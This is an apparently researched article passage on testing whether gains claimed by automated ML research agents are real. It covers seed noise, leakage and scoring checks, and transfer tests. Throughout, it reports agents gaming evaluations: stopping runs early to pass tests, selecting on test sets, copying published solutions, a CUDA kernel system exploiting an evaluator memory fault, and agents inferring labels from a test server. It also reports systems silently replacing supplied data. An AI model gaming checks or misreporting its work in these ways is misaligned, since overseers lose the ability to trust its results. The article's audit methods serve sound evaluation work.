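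Changing the seed can't improve a training recipe, but the acceptance rule couldn't distinguish a new seed from a useful edit. The entry also indicates roughly how large the noise was, because by that point in the search a new seed was enough to set a record. In the same discussion, Karpathy wrote that many of the agent's changes seemed to be adjustments to existing settings, which often have small effects.

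In a later, longer run, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, according to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. VentureBeat reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

This is much better evidence than the agent's own score. The larger model required new training runs, and the leaderboard for this task uses a different measure, a group of benchmarks called CORE, so luck with the small model's validation text is unlikely to produce a gain there. But the 11% is the combined effect of the 20 changes, so some of them could be useless or slightly harmful. By the same rough formula, 700 edits with no effect would produce about six false improvements.

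Karpathy expects larger laboratories to work similarly. Kahn quotes him as saying they would have agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This resembles a screener's practice of running cheap tests before expensive ones, and the winners are measured again at each promotion.

VentureBeat quotes a GitHub user, alexisthual, who asked whether running so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The article also quotes Karpathy calling the gains "real and substantial", but he was answering someone else's question about whether a fall in validation error from 0.9979 to 0.9697 over 126 experiments was noticeable. The result on the larger model answers part of alexisthual's concern for these 20 changes, but it is little evidence of what would happen over the next several thousand experiments on the same text. A second validation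 set that the agent never sees would be an easy way to find out.

### Ten thousand runs on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest started by the researcher Keller Jordan, has a rule for retesting winners. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters until its validation loss reaches 3.28. The original contest measures training time, while a newer track counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights. A claimed result must beat the target loss by more than the noise, so that contestants can't win by searching for a lucky random seed.

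Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a rule close to the speedrun's own. To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe eight times, and the average loss must be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand claims. If the noise is normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs. Because of the margin, even the starting recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass, although the public leaderboard had accepted it at 3,250.

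The number of runs has to be fixed in advance. In earlier experiments, the AI company Prime Intellect saw models abuse the number of samples to pass the statistical test. An agent can do this by adding runs one at a time and stopping as soon as the average looks good enough, so each run gives it another chance to pass by luck. If a researcher checks a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first success, the real rate is about 19%.

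Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs and the eight seeds so that agents could not choose seeds that favored their results. But an agent that makes many claims sees its results on the same eight seeds each time, so its changes could gradually overfit to them. Retesting the final record on eight new seeds would guard against this.

Prime Intellect ran its first large trial in May 2026. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks. Claude Code's best recipe took 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. The agents repeated their candidate recipes before claiming a record. They ran a 2,950-step recipe 31 times and a 2,949-step recipe eight times.

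Repeating a recipe shows whether it works as a whole. To find out which parts were responsible, the agents used leave-one-out pruning, removing one component at a time and retraining. They could drop any component whose removal didn't make the result worse. In the most thorough round, which also retuned some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps because some components had been making the result worse.

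Pruning took only about 5% of the runs, and Prime Intellect found that the agents rarely did it unprompted and tended to add components instead. A loop that never removes anything keeps every false hit it has accepted, along with real improvements that later changes have made unnecessary. The agent also has to remove components one at a time and retrain after each removal. If two components do the same job, removing either one will appear harmless, but removing both would do harm.

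In the later experiment, which covered 153 runs by 18 models, the more successful agents handled noise more carefully. They repeated borderline results on three seeds and ran all eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. After adding a new component, they tested the older ones again. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new form of normalization had made them useless.

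Weaker models tended to reject ideas after one unlucky run. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful kind of normalization because of errors in its own code. Retesting only the winners will never reveal these false negatives. Screeners have the same problem because they seldom retest compounds that missed the threshold.

The comparison between models is also subject to a winner's curse. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, picked the best after 24 hours, and continued it if it looked promising. Each model's rank therefore reflects its best attempt, and a typical attempt would do worse. The company acknowledges that results vary a lot from run to run. The records are probably sound, because they passed the eight-run test.

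### Parameter Golf and the missing failures

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest gives contestants ten minutes on eight H100 processors to train a small language model that predicts text as accurately as possible. A new record must beat the current one by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction error, and contestants must submit enough runs to show this margin at the 1% significance level. Improvements that only make the program faster do not need this evidence.

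| | NanoGPT speedrun, steps track | Parameter Golf |
|---|---|---|
| What a recipe must beat | A fixed loss of 3.28 | The current record |
| Minimum improvement | None beyond the noise margin | 0.005 nats |
| Chance of a lucky pass at the boundary | About 0.1%, in Prime Intellect's version | 1% |

The minimum improvement makes Parameter Golf very hard to win by luck, even though its 1% threshold is more lenient than 0.1%. If its noise is similar to the speedrun's, with a standard deviation of 0.0013, the average of three runs has to beat the current record by about 0.0067, treating the record's score as exact. For an edit with no effect, that is about nine standard errors, so even thousands of worthless entries would not produce a false record. However, the contest also rejects every real gain smaller than 0.005 unless a contestant combines it with others.

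The two rules also differ in how past luck affects later entries. A speedrun recipe always has to reach the same loss. In Parameter Golf, the current record is the best of many entries, so its score may be slightly too good. The next contestant then has to overcome that luck as well as the margin, which is the same effect as lock-in.

Both contests publish their winners but not the failed attempts, which make up most of the search. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on the speedrun's main track and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Four of the recent records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person, but the published history does not show how many attempts the agents made, how much computing they used or how closely people directed them.

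For a single record, the missing count of attempts is not a serious problem if the contestant chose the recipe first and then ran the final test on fresh seeds. Those runs are unbiased however many attempts came before them. The count matters much more to anyone who wants to know how productive the agents are, because they can't calculate a success rate from the successes alone. Prime Intellect avoided this problem by releasing the logs of all its runs, including the failures.

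Station, one of the four agent systems, also found that the speedrun's compiled code silently ignored a setting called window_size, a bug that human contributors had missed for months. While the bug was there, anyone who tested a new value of that setting would have measured only noise, and rerunning the test with new seeds would not have revealed why.

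## Testing an ML gain for bugs, leakage and faulty scoring

Unlike rerunning with new seeds, a direct test could have exposed the speedrun setting that the code ignored. If a researcher changes a setting drastically, keeps every seed fixed and gets an identical model, the program isn't using the setting. This test is the ML equivalent of a counter-screen, like the protein-free version of the Rtt109 assay, which revealed compounds that changed the signal even with no enzyme to inhibit. To design a counter-screen for an ML gain, a researcher picks one alternative explanation for the gain and plans a run whose outcome depends on whether that explanation is true.

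| Alternative explanation | Test | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| Something other than the proposed mechanism caused the gain | Switch the mechanism off and keep everything else | Most of the gain remains |
| The baseline had less tuning | Give the baseline the same number of trials | The gap closes |
| The program trains on evaluation labels | Shuffle all the labels before the program starts | The score stays above chance |
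| The training data include copies of evaluation records | Search for overlap, remove the copies and retrain | The gain shrinks |
| The scorer is faulty, or the agent changed it | Rescore the saved outputs with code the agent cannot edit | The two scores disagree |
| The scorer gives credit for nothing | Score an empty answer | The empty answer earns points |
| The agent used different evaluation data | Compare the scored records with the official list | Some records are missing or new |

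The last three tests need no retraining, so a team can run them on every edit the agent keeps. The others take at least as much compute as the original experiment, and several times more when seed noise is large, so a team might save them for the edits it plans to build on.

### Switching off the mechanism and tuning the baseline

Suppose an agent adds a memory module to a language model and the score rises by 0.010. The module also adds parameters, which might have raised the score even without the memory. Deleting the module would remove both the memory and the parameters, so it would not show how much each contributed. A better control keeps the parameters and disables only the memory, for instance by feeding the module a constant input. If this version still gains 0.008, only about a fifth of the improvement depends on the memory.

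The comparison has the same noise as any other. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.002, distinguishing a gain of 0.010 from one of 0.008 takes about 20 runs of each version, by the formula given earlier.

A new method can also score higher because the agent put more effort into it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues recreated this fault in a small controlled task, based on a public discussion of Karpathy's autoresearch. They asked the coding agent Codex to compare two optimizers, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a version with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Codex recommended momentum, which classified 215 of 240 validation records correctly, compared with 205 for plain SGD. But Codex had trained the plain version once and the momentum version 167 times with different settings.

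The researchers then repeated the task with a review tool that prompts Codex to check its conclusions against the code and the run records. This time Codex reported that it had given momentum 99 trials and plain SGD only one, and that the optimizer alone might not explain the gain. It did not give plain SGD the missing trials in either case, so the comparison remains unsettled.

### Finding evaluation data in the training set

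If a researcher shuffles the labels, they know what score to expect from a correct program. When the task is to sort records into two equally common classes, nothing in a record predicts its shuffled label, so a correct program will get about 50% right on the evaluation data. A program that mixes evaluation records into its training data can memorize their shuffled labels and score higher.

This test can miss copies that were in the dataset from the start, because shuffling gives a record and its copy unrelated labels. It can also miss small leaks. With 120 evaluation records, the score of a program with no leak varies by about 4.6 points (one standard deviation) around 50%. A program that had memorized eight of the records would score 53.3% on average, which is within that range.

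An overlap search looks for the copies directly. The simplest version computes a digital fingerprint of each record and finds fingerprints that occur in both the training and evaluation data. This catches only identical records, since changing one pixel or comma changes the fingerprint. Finding altered copies requires a measure of similarity, such as the longest run of words that two texts share. A loose threshold flags ordinary resemblances, while a strict one misses heavily edited copies. Knowing where each training example came from can help settle doubtful cases.

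Such records exposed a leak in another of Sun and colleagues' controlled tasks, adapted from an issue a user reported on autoresearch's public tracker. Codex had up to six evaluations to improve a classifier. The baseline got 86 of 120 validation records right (71.67%). One candidate added 80 samples to the original 200 training samples and got 90 right (75.00%). Without the review tool, Codex chose this candidate and reported a gain of 3.33 percentage points. With the tool, it traced where the added samples came from and found that 8 were altered copies of validation records. It disclosed the leak and kept the baseline.

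A fingerprint search would have missed these copies because they were not identical to the originals. The leak was large enough to explain the four-record gain, but the experiment does not show that it did. To find out, Codex could have retrained the classifier with only the other 72 samples. A score of about 86 would have suggested that the copies caused the gain, and a score of about 90 would have suggested that the rest of the pool was useful.

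The gain was weak evidence even without the leak. At best, the candidate got four records right that the baseline had missed, and missed none that the baseline had got right. If a coin flip decided which model got each of those four records right, all four would favor the same model one time in eight.

Correcting a fault can also leave a gain intact. In a third task, Codex compared a new search method with random search on 24 problems. A technical failure forced it to use backup code, which changed how the program assigned random seeds. With the faulty seeding, the new method lowered the average error measure from 42.6 to 30.6. In a separate attempt, the review tool led Codex to correct the seeding and rerun the method, and the measure fell to 28.6. The two attempts may have differed in other ways, but the gain did not depend on the fault.

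### Four faults in two AI scientists

Luo and colleagues built counter-screens for Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from an idea to a finished paper. They invented a task that the systems' language models could not have seen in training. In this task, a program has to learn to tell whether a row of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule, such as containing exactly three triangles.

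To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the evaluation labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it would score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the program had access to the evaluation labels.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of 20 runs, scoring 71% where the limit was 70%. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it in five of 20, scoring 100% in three of them. Luo and colleagues found that the systems had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had generated themselves, sometimes without disclosing this in the paper. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data.

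The score limit therefore caught a fault that the researchers had not designed it to catch. It missed a fault in another run, where Agent Laboratory generated its own data, because the score was only 66%, below the limit of 70%.

The most serious fault was in how the systems choose which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them, at first in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored test results when selecting experiments, as it should, would have made the same choices as before.

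| Candidate chosen, as a share of 200 trials | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation data | 0.0% | 49.0% |

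Both systems were using the test set as a selection set. This is strong evidence because only the test scores had changed.

The other two faults looked more like carelessness than a search for flattering results. When asked to pick four of 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose benchmarks from the easiest fifth 18.0% of the time, rising to 47.1% when the prompt included the best previous score on each benchmark.

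For the metric test, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and arranged for one to come out lower. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the prompt listed first. With one order, it reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, even when that measure gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead.

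Luo and colleagues recommend that developers release the complete logs and code, and that journals require them for AI-generated papers. To test this, they had a language model look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it. With the paper alone, the model was right 51.4% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, catching 78.3% of the faulty projects but also flagging 30.0% of the sound ones. Ding and colleagues found that most systems do not provide the records this remedy needs.

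These results come from two systems using 2025 models, so the rates may not apply to newer ones, but the tests would work on any system that keeps a log.

### The speed-ups of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known scoring fault in automated ML research involves the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that writes CUDA kernels. These are small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia graphics processors. The system proposes many versions of a kernel, checks each for correctness, measures its speed and builds on the fastest correct ones. The speed baseline was PyTorch, a widely used ML library.

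*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 20 February 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186. It claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations. Sakana AI also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

The company had published the kernels, so outside readers could examine them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code. This sometimes let a kernel skip the correctness check, so a fast kernel could score well without doing the required calculation. Rerunning the same evaluation would have given the same false result.

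By 24 February, Sakana AI had acknowledged the fault in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated". Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* reports that preliminary corrected gains were closer to 10% to 100%.

That September the company published a revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), in which Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. After they excluded tasks with exploitable faults, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Just three false speed-ups of 100 times among 200 tasks would be enough to raise the average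 from 1.49 to about 3.

Some of the faults were in the tasks. Lange and colleagues cite an analysis by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks. In some, the correct outputs were so close to zero that a wrong answer could fall within the permitted error. In others, the PyTorch baseline was inefficient, so a kernel could be correct and much faster without being impressive. For example, multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row, but a baseline that does the full matrix multiplication spends most of its time multiplying by zeros.

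Sakana AI's new evaluator checks each kernel on several inputs and starting states, and measures its speed in more than one way. A kernel that works for only one input should now fail. Excluding the faulty tasks was cruder because it also removed any real gains on them, so the 1.49 is not an exact correction of the 3.13.

Other researchers can still use the original kernels if they check them first. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, the researchers reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel in Sakana AI's archive. If it exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. Starting with the fastest makes sense because a kernel that skips the required computation is likely to be among them.

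A team can also look for scoring faults without knowing what they are. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes thousands of agent runs in which the agent saw one score while the researchers withheld a set of more realistic tasks. If the visible score rises much more than the score on the withheld tasks, something is wrong, but a team can't tell from the gap alone whether the cause is a faulty scorer or an unlucky selection set.

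### An audit of 15 agent benchmarks

The Sakana AI case does not show how common such faults are. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 2,385 traces (complete records of an agent's attempt at a task) from 15 benchmarks.

The researchers required three pieces of evidence before counting a trace as a problem. The benchmark had to offer an unintended shortcut, such as a published solution or a readable answer file, the agent had to use it, and the scorer had to give credit for the result. Opening a hidden file without using it did not count. They made an exception for scorers that gave undeserved credit without any action by the agent. A language model made the initial judgments, and further checks compared them with the run records.

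| Benchmark | Traces audited | Supported scoring problem | Chosen because they looked suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | No |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 7.7% | Yes |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% | No |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% | No |

The percentages range from 0% to 67%, but those for five of the benchmarks probably overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers audited only traces that already looked suspicious. The 67% figure, for Frontier Science, covers only successful attempts. Agents made 960 attempts at its scientific questions and 494 passed, so the 331 problem traces make up 34% of all attempts. In most of those traces, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution.

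Frontier Science also accounts for 331 of the 431 problem traces, and the problem rate across everything else is about 5%. Four of the five groups with no problems came from internal test suites at Tencent, where some of the researchers work. Those suites may be well designed, but outsiders have less chance to check them.

On 53 Frontier Science traces that people had labelled by hand, the judging model found 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two others. Because it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged, the true rate of copying among successful Frontier Science attempts may be above 67%.

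The audit also measured the effect of some of these problems by comparing scores with and without a shortcut. In one case, an empty submission received full marks, a difference of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the task was to work out which variables cause which, but the order of the variables in the data revealed much of the answer. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. In all five comparisons, the shortcut raised the score by at least 0.447. These results show how severe a fault can be, but five selected cases are weak evidence of the average effect.

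### Planting false improvements

When a team's checks find no faults, the results may be sound or the checks may be poor. The team can find out which by planting false improvements among those the agent reports and counting how many the checks catch, much as screeners test an assay with nuisance compounds.

Sun and colleagues did this with software by planting 500 changes in 100 projects. Each change made the program behave differently from its documentation. One type of change replaced exact-match scoring with a looser measure of similarity. The projects' existing tests still passed, so only a reviewer who understood the code could notice the difference.

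Language models then reviewed the projects using a tool that organizes the evidence. The researchers analysed the failures of three models. These models did not correctly locate 22% to 49% of the changes, depending on the model and on which of two other models graded its answers. In most of these failures, the model had seen the relevant code but misjudged it.

False alarms were also a problem. In a separate test with 50 altered and 50 unaltered projects, the most selective of the three models, GLM-5.3, flagged 76% of the altered projects and 12% of the unaltered ones. If one project in ten had a fault, about 41% of the model's flags would be correct. That is accurate enough for choosing which projects a person should examine, but not for rejecting projects automatically.

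*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports better results with more obvious faults. It compared three ways of detecting coding agents that cheat on their tests. A language model was highly effective at recognizing unambiguous cases, and additional hidden tests helped very little. This is consistent with the weaker results above, because openly tampering with a test is easier to recognize than a plausible change to what a program does. A check that catches every obvious fault may still miss most subtle ones, so the planted set should include both kinds.

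For a loop that edits training code, a team could plant a seed change described as a new idea, a data pool containing a few altered validation records, and an edit with a convincing rationale but no effect. The team should choose faults that produce a higher score on the selection set, since the loop would discard the others before they were checked.

A small set of planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the share the checks catch. If they catch 15 of 20, the measured rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. Even if they catch all 20, they could be missing up to 14% of such faults. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault in the set, and it doesn't measure how often the agent produces them.

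The estimate is still useful for judging results that pass. Suppose 20% of an agent's reported gains come from faults like the planted ones, and the checks catch 75% of these without rejecting any real gains. About 6% of the results that pass will be false. The team has to remove every planted edit afterwards, because the agent will build on any that remain.

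## Repeating an ML result with new code, new data and larger models

A gain that survives new seeds and a search for bugs may still depend on one program, one dataset or one model size. Chemists retest a hit with a fresh sample and an orthogonal assay, and ML researchers can similarly run two further kinds of test. In a reimplementation test, someone rewrites the program from a description of the idea, without using the original code. In a transfer test, researchers try the idea on another dataset, metric, model family or scale.

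| What changes | Claim that a success supports | Why a real gain might still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The idea produces the gain, and not just one version of the code | The new code has a bug, or the description omits an important detail |
| Dataset | The gain does not depend on the first dataset | The idea uses a feature that only some data have |
| Metric | The gain is not a quirk of one way of scoring | The second metric is too noisy or measures something else |
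| Model family | Other kinds of model benefit too | The idea suits only one design |
| Scale | The idea works at the size where people will use it | Settings tuned on a small model do not suit a large one |

A team needs to run only the tests that match its claim. A failed reimplementation matters little if the team plans to keep using the exact program on the same kind of data.

### Writing the same idea many times

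A description of an idea leaves many choices to whoever writes the code. For example, it might call for removing uninformative columns from a table without specifying how many. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter by having AI agents implement the same ideas repeatedly. The agents made 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks in which a program learns to sort table rows into classes. The baseline was a standard classifier that combines many small decision trees.

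The main comparison covers 18 of the tasks. For each task, a language model described four ideas, such as stopping training early or filtering the columns, and the researchers made no further changes to the descriptions. An agent then wrote five programs for each idea. The researchers scored these on one part of the data, chose the idea with the best average, and kept its highest-scoring program. They then compared that program with twelve new programs for the same idea on another part of the data. They did this with two kinds of agent, a bounded one limited to four calls to its language model and a freer one that could read and edit files over a longer session.

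| Average gain over the baseline, in percentage points | Bounded agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Selected program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The drop from the first row to the second includes the winner's curse and the effect of a slightly larger training set in the final test. The drop from the second row to the third is the part of the gain that came from the selected program rather than the idea it implements. That part is 0.38 points for the bounded agent (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points for the freer one (0.05 to 1.12). On average, it accounts for more than half of the gain on new data.

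A few tasks account for most of this difference. On the median task, the selected program's advantage was about 0.03 points with the bounded agent and 0.02 with the freer one. With either agent, the selected program beat the fresh ones on ten tasks, tied on six and lost on two. Leaving out the most influential task lowers the average advantage to 0.20 points with the bounded agent and 0.14 with the freer one.

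Failed attempts also lower the average for fresh programs, because a program that crashed or ran out of time counted as a 10% loss of accuracy relative to the baseline. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with programs that a language model had judged faithful to their descriptions. The average advantage was then 0.29 points for the bounded agent and 0.33 for the freer one, but excluding one task reduced the freer agent's advantage to 0.01. The study is good evidence that a selected program can be much better than its idea, but weak evidence that this is common.

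In a more typical case, twelve programs that faithfully implemented the same idea each got between 138 and 140 of 160 test items right. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

Ning and colleagues also asked whether testing more programs per idea leads to a better choice of idea. Judging each idea by the average of five programs instead of one made no clear difference, and neither did using the average of three instead of the best of three. With only 18 tasks, the tests could have missed a modest benefit. All the programs came from one family of language models and used small datasets, so the figures may not apply to neural networks.

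### New programs or new seeds

A team testing an idea can spend its next training run on a new seed or on a new program. Suppose it writes J programs and runs each with K seeds. Let σ_M be the standard deviation between programs and σ_R the standard deviation between seeds. The variance of the idea's average score is then

σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK)

Extra seeds shrink only the second term, while extra programs shrink both. But each program costs c_M to write and check, and each run costs c_R, so a budget B pays for J = B/(c_M + Kc_R) programs. The variance is lowest when the number of seeds per program is

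K* = (σ_R/σ_M) × √(c_M/c_R)

Since K has to be a whole number, the practical question is whether to run a second seed. Doing so lowers the variance only if

c_M/c_R > 2σ_M²/σ_R²

In Ning and colleagues' experiment, writing and checking a program cost 2.6 times as much as a training run with the bounded agent and 3.7 times as much with the freer one. Running a second seed would have been worthwhile only if these ratios had been above about 13 and 9.5, respectively. The thresholds are high because changing the seed made little difference to accuracy, which was the same with all three seeds for at least 69% of the programs that completed all their runs.

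At the bounded agent's computing times, 1,000 seconds would be enough for about 20 programs with one seed each, or 13 with three seeds each. The second plan uses nearly twice as many training runs, but its estimate of the idea's average has about 40% more variance.

When a model takes hours to train and an agent can write the code in minutes, the rule favors new programs even more strongly. If writing a program takes a tenth as long as running it, a second seed is worthwhile only when the seed variance is more than 20 times the variance between programs. This assumes that the agent can write correct versions of the idea and that checking them takes little time. The rule applies only to estimating an idea's average quality. A team that wants to know how reliably one program trains should run that program with more seeds.

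Ning and colleagues also used their saved scores to test a plan that takes 12 programs instead of 20. It starts with one program for each of four ideas, then adds four more for each of the two leading ideas. With the freer agent, the idea this plan chose fell short of the best one by 0.32 points on average, compared with 0.27 for the full 20 programs and 0.41 for the first four alone. With the bounded agent, four programs did about as well as 20.

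### Optimizers under equal tuning

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and researchers proposing replacements often claim that these reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

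They found that many of the claims relied on a weak baseline. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore look twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

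The researchers tuned each optimizer separately because using the same settings for all of them would have been unfair. The best weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. They changed one setting at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then calculated how much training data AdamW would need to match each optimizer's final loss. By this measure, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

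Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speed-up over AdamW, shows why new code is useful. Its developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. In the code that Wen and colleagues used, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models below 0.5 billion parameters. Rerunning the original code with new seeds would have kept the shuffling fault, and probably the apparent gain.

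The speed-ups also shrank as models grew. The best optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately. They were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. Muon led when models trained on one to four times the usual amount for their size, but Soap and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, overtook it at eight times the usual amount.

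At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but scored slightly lower on a second metric, the average over ten benchmarks (67.0% versus 67.2%). The improvement in loss may still be real. On one benchmark, two of the optimizers differed by four points, so the average may be too noisy to reveal such a small gain.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, offer another explanation for the shrinking speed-ups. The best learning rate changes as a model's layers get wider, and few teams have the compute to retune a large model from scratch. In the paper's experiments, rules that adjust the learning rate and weight decay for size kept Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared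 when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

Small tuning errors matter because the loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If the loss L is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of compute, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05, which makes this factor 20. At that value, a loss 1.2% too high would make a true 1.4× speed-up look like 1.1×.

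Wen and colleagues predicted their settings for the largest models from the trend in smaller ones. They checked this with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. A similar search for Muon would help show whether poor settings explain its decline. The size of the advantage at this scale is uncertain, but neither study found a twofold speed-up over well-tuned AdamW.

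### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic tested whether methods discovered by agents would transfer to new tasks and a larger model. Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the problem they gave the agents: to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. Progress on it might help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

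PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and S is its accuracy after training with only the weak model's help. A method scores 0 if the strong model is no better than the weak model and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

The agents searched for methods on a task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

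This score is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions to the test server without limit. The researchers acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a selection set. Agents also found ways to cheat, such as training with many random seeds and building on the luckiest run, or changing one prediction at a time to learn the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic says it disqualified the hacks it detected.

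The researchers then tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding tasks. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it was about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code. The failure therefore suggests that the method needs reasonably accurate initial predictions, and does not mean that the original gain was false.

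New data can also share the old data's weaknesses. While developing the mathematics and coding tasks, the researchers found that agents could score well without using the weak model's labels. In mathematics, for example, the most common answer to a problem was often correct. Such shortcuts also worked on the separate test sets, even though these contained different kinds of problems. A transfer test can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new data, just as an orthogonal assay must not share the first assay's weakness.

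The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The published results therefore don't show how the method that scored 0.97 would perform at this scale. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues suspect that the test was too crude. They measured the large model's preferences by making it choose A or B in a single token, which gave a weak signal, and they did not try letting it reason first.

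The researchers also warn that a search on small models can miss good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed in their experiment, but might work on more capable models. In later work, Anthropic had its agents work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, the agents found a method that closed 65% of a measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is evidence that agents can find useful methods when they work on a large model, but not that methods they find on small models will transfer to larger ones.

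### Agents as replicators

Reimplementation takes a lot of work, so it would be useful if agents could do it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 19 records from the NanoGPT speedrun. For each record, an agent received the previous record's code and had to reproduce the improvement. It could also receive hints as pseudocode, a written description or a short paper. The score was the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered. For example, if a record cut the training time from ten minutes to eight, an agent that reached nine would score 0.5.

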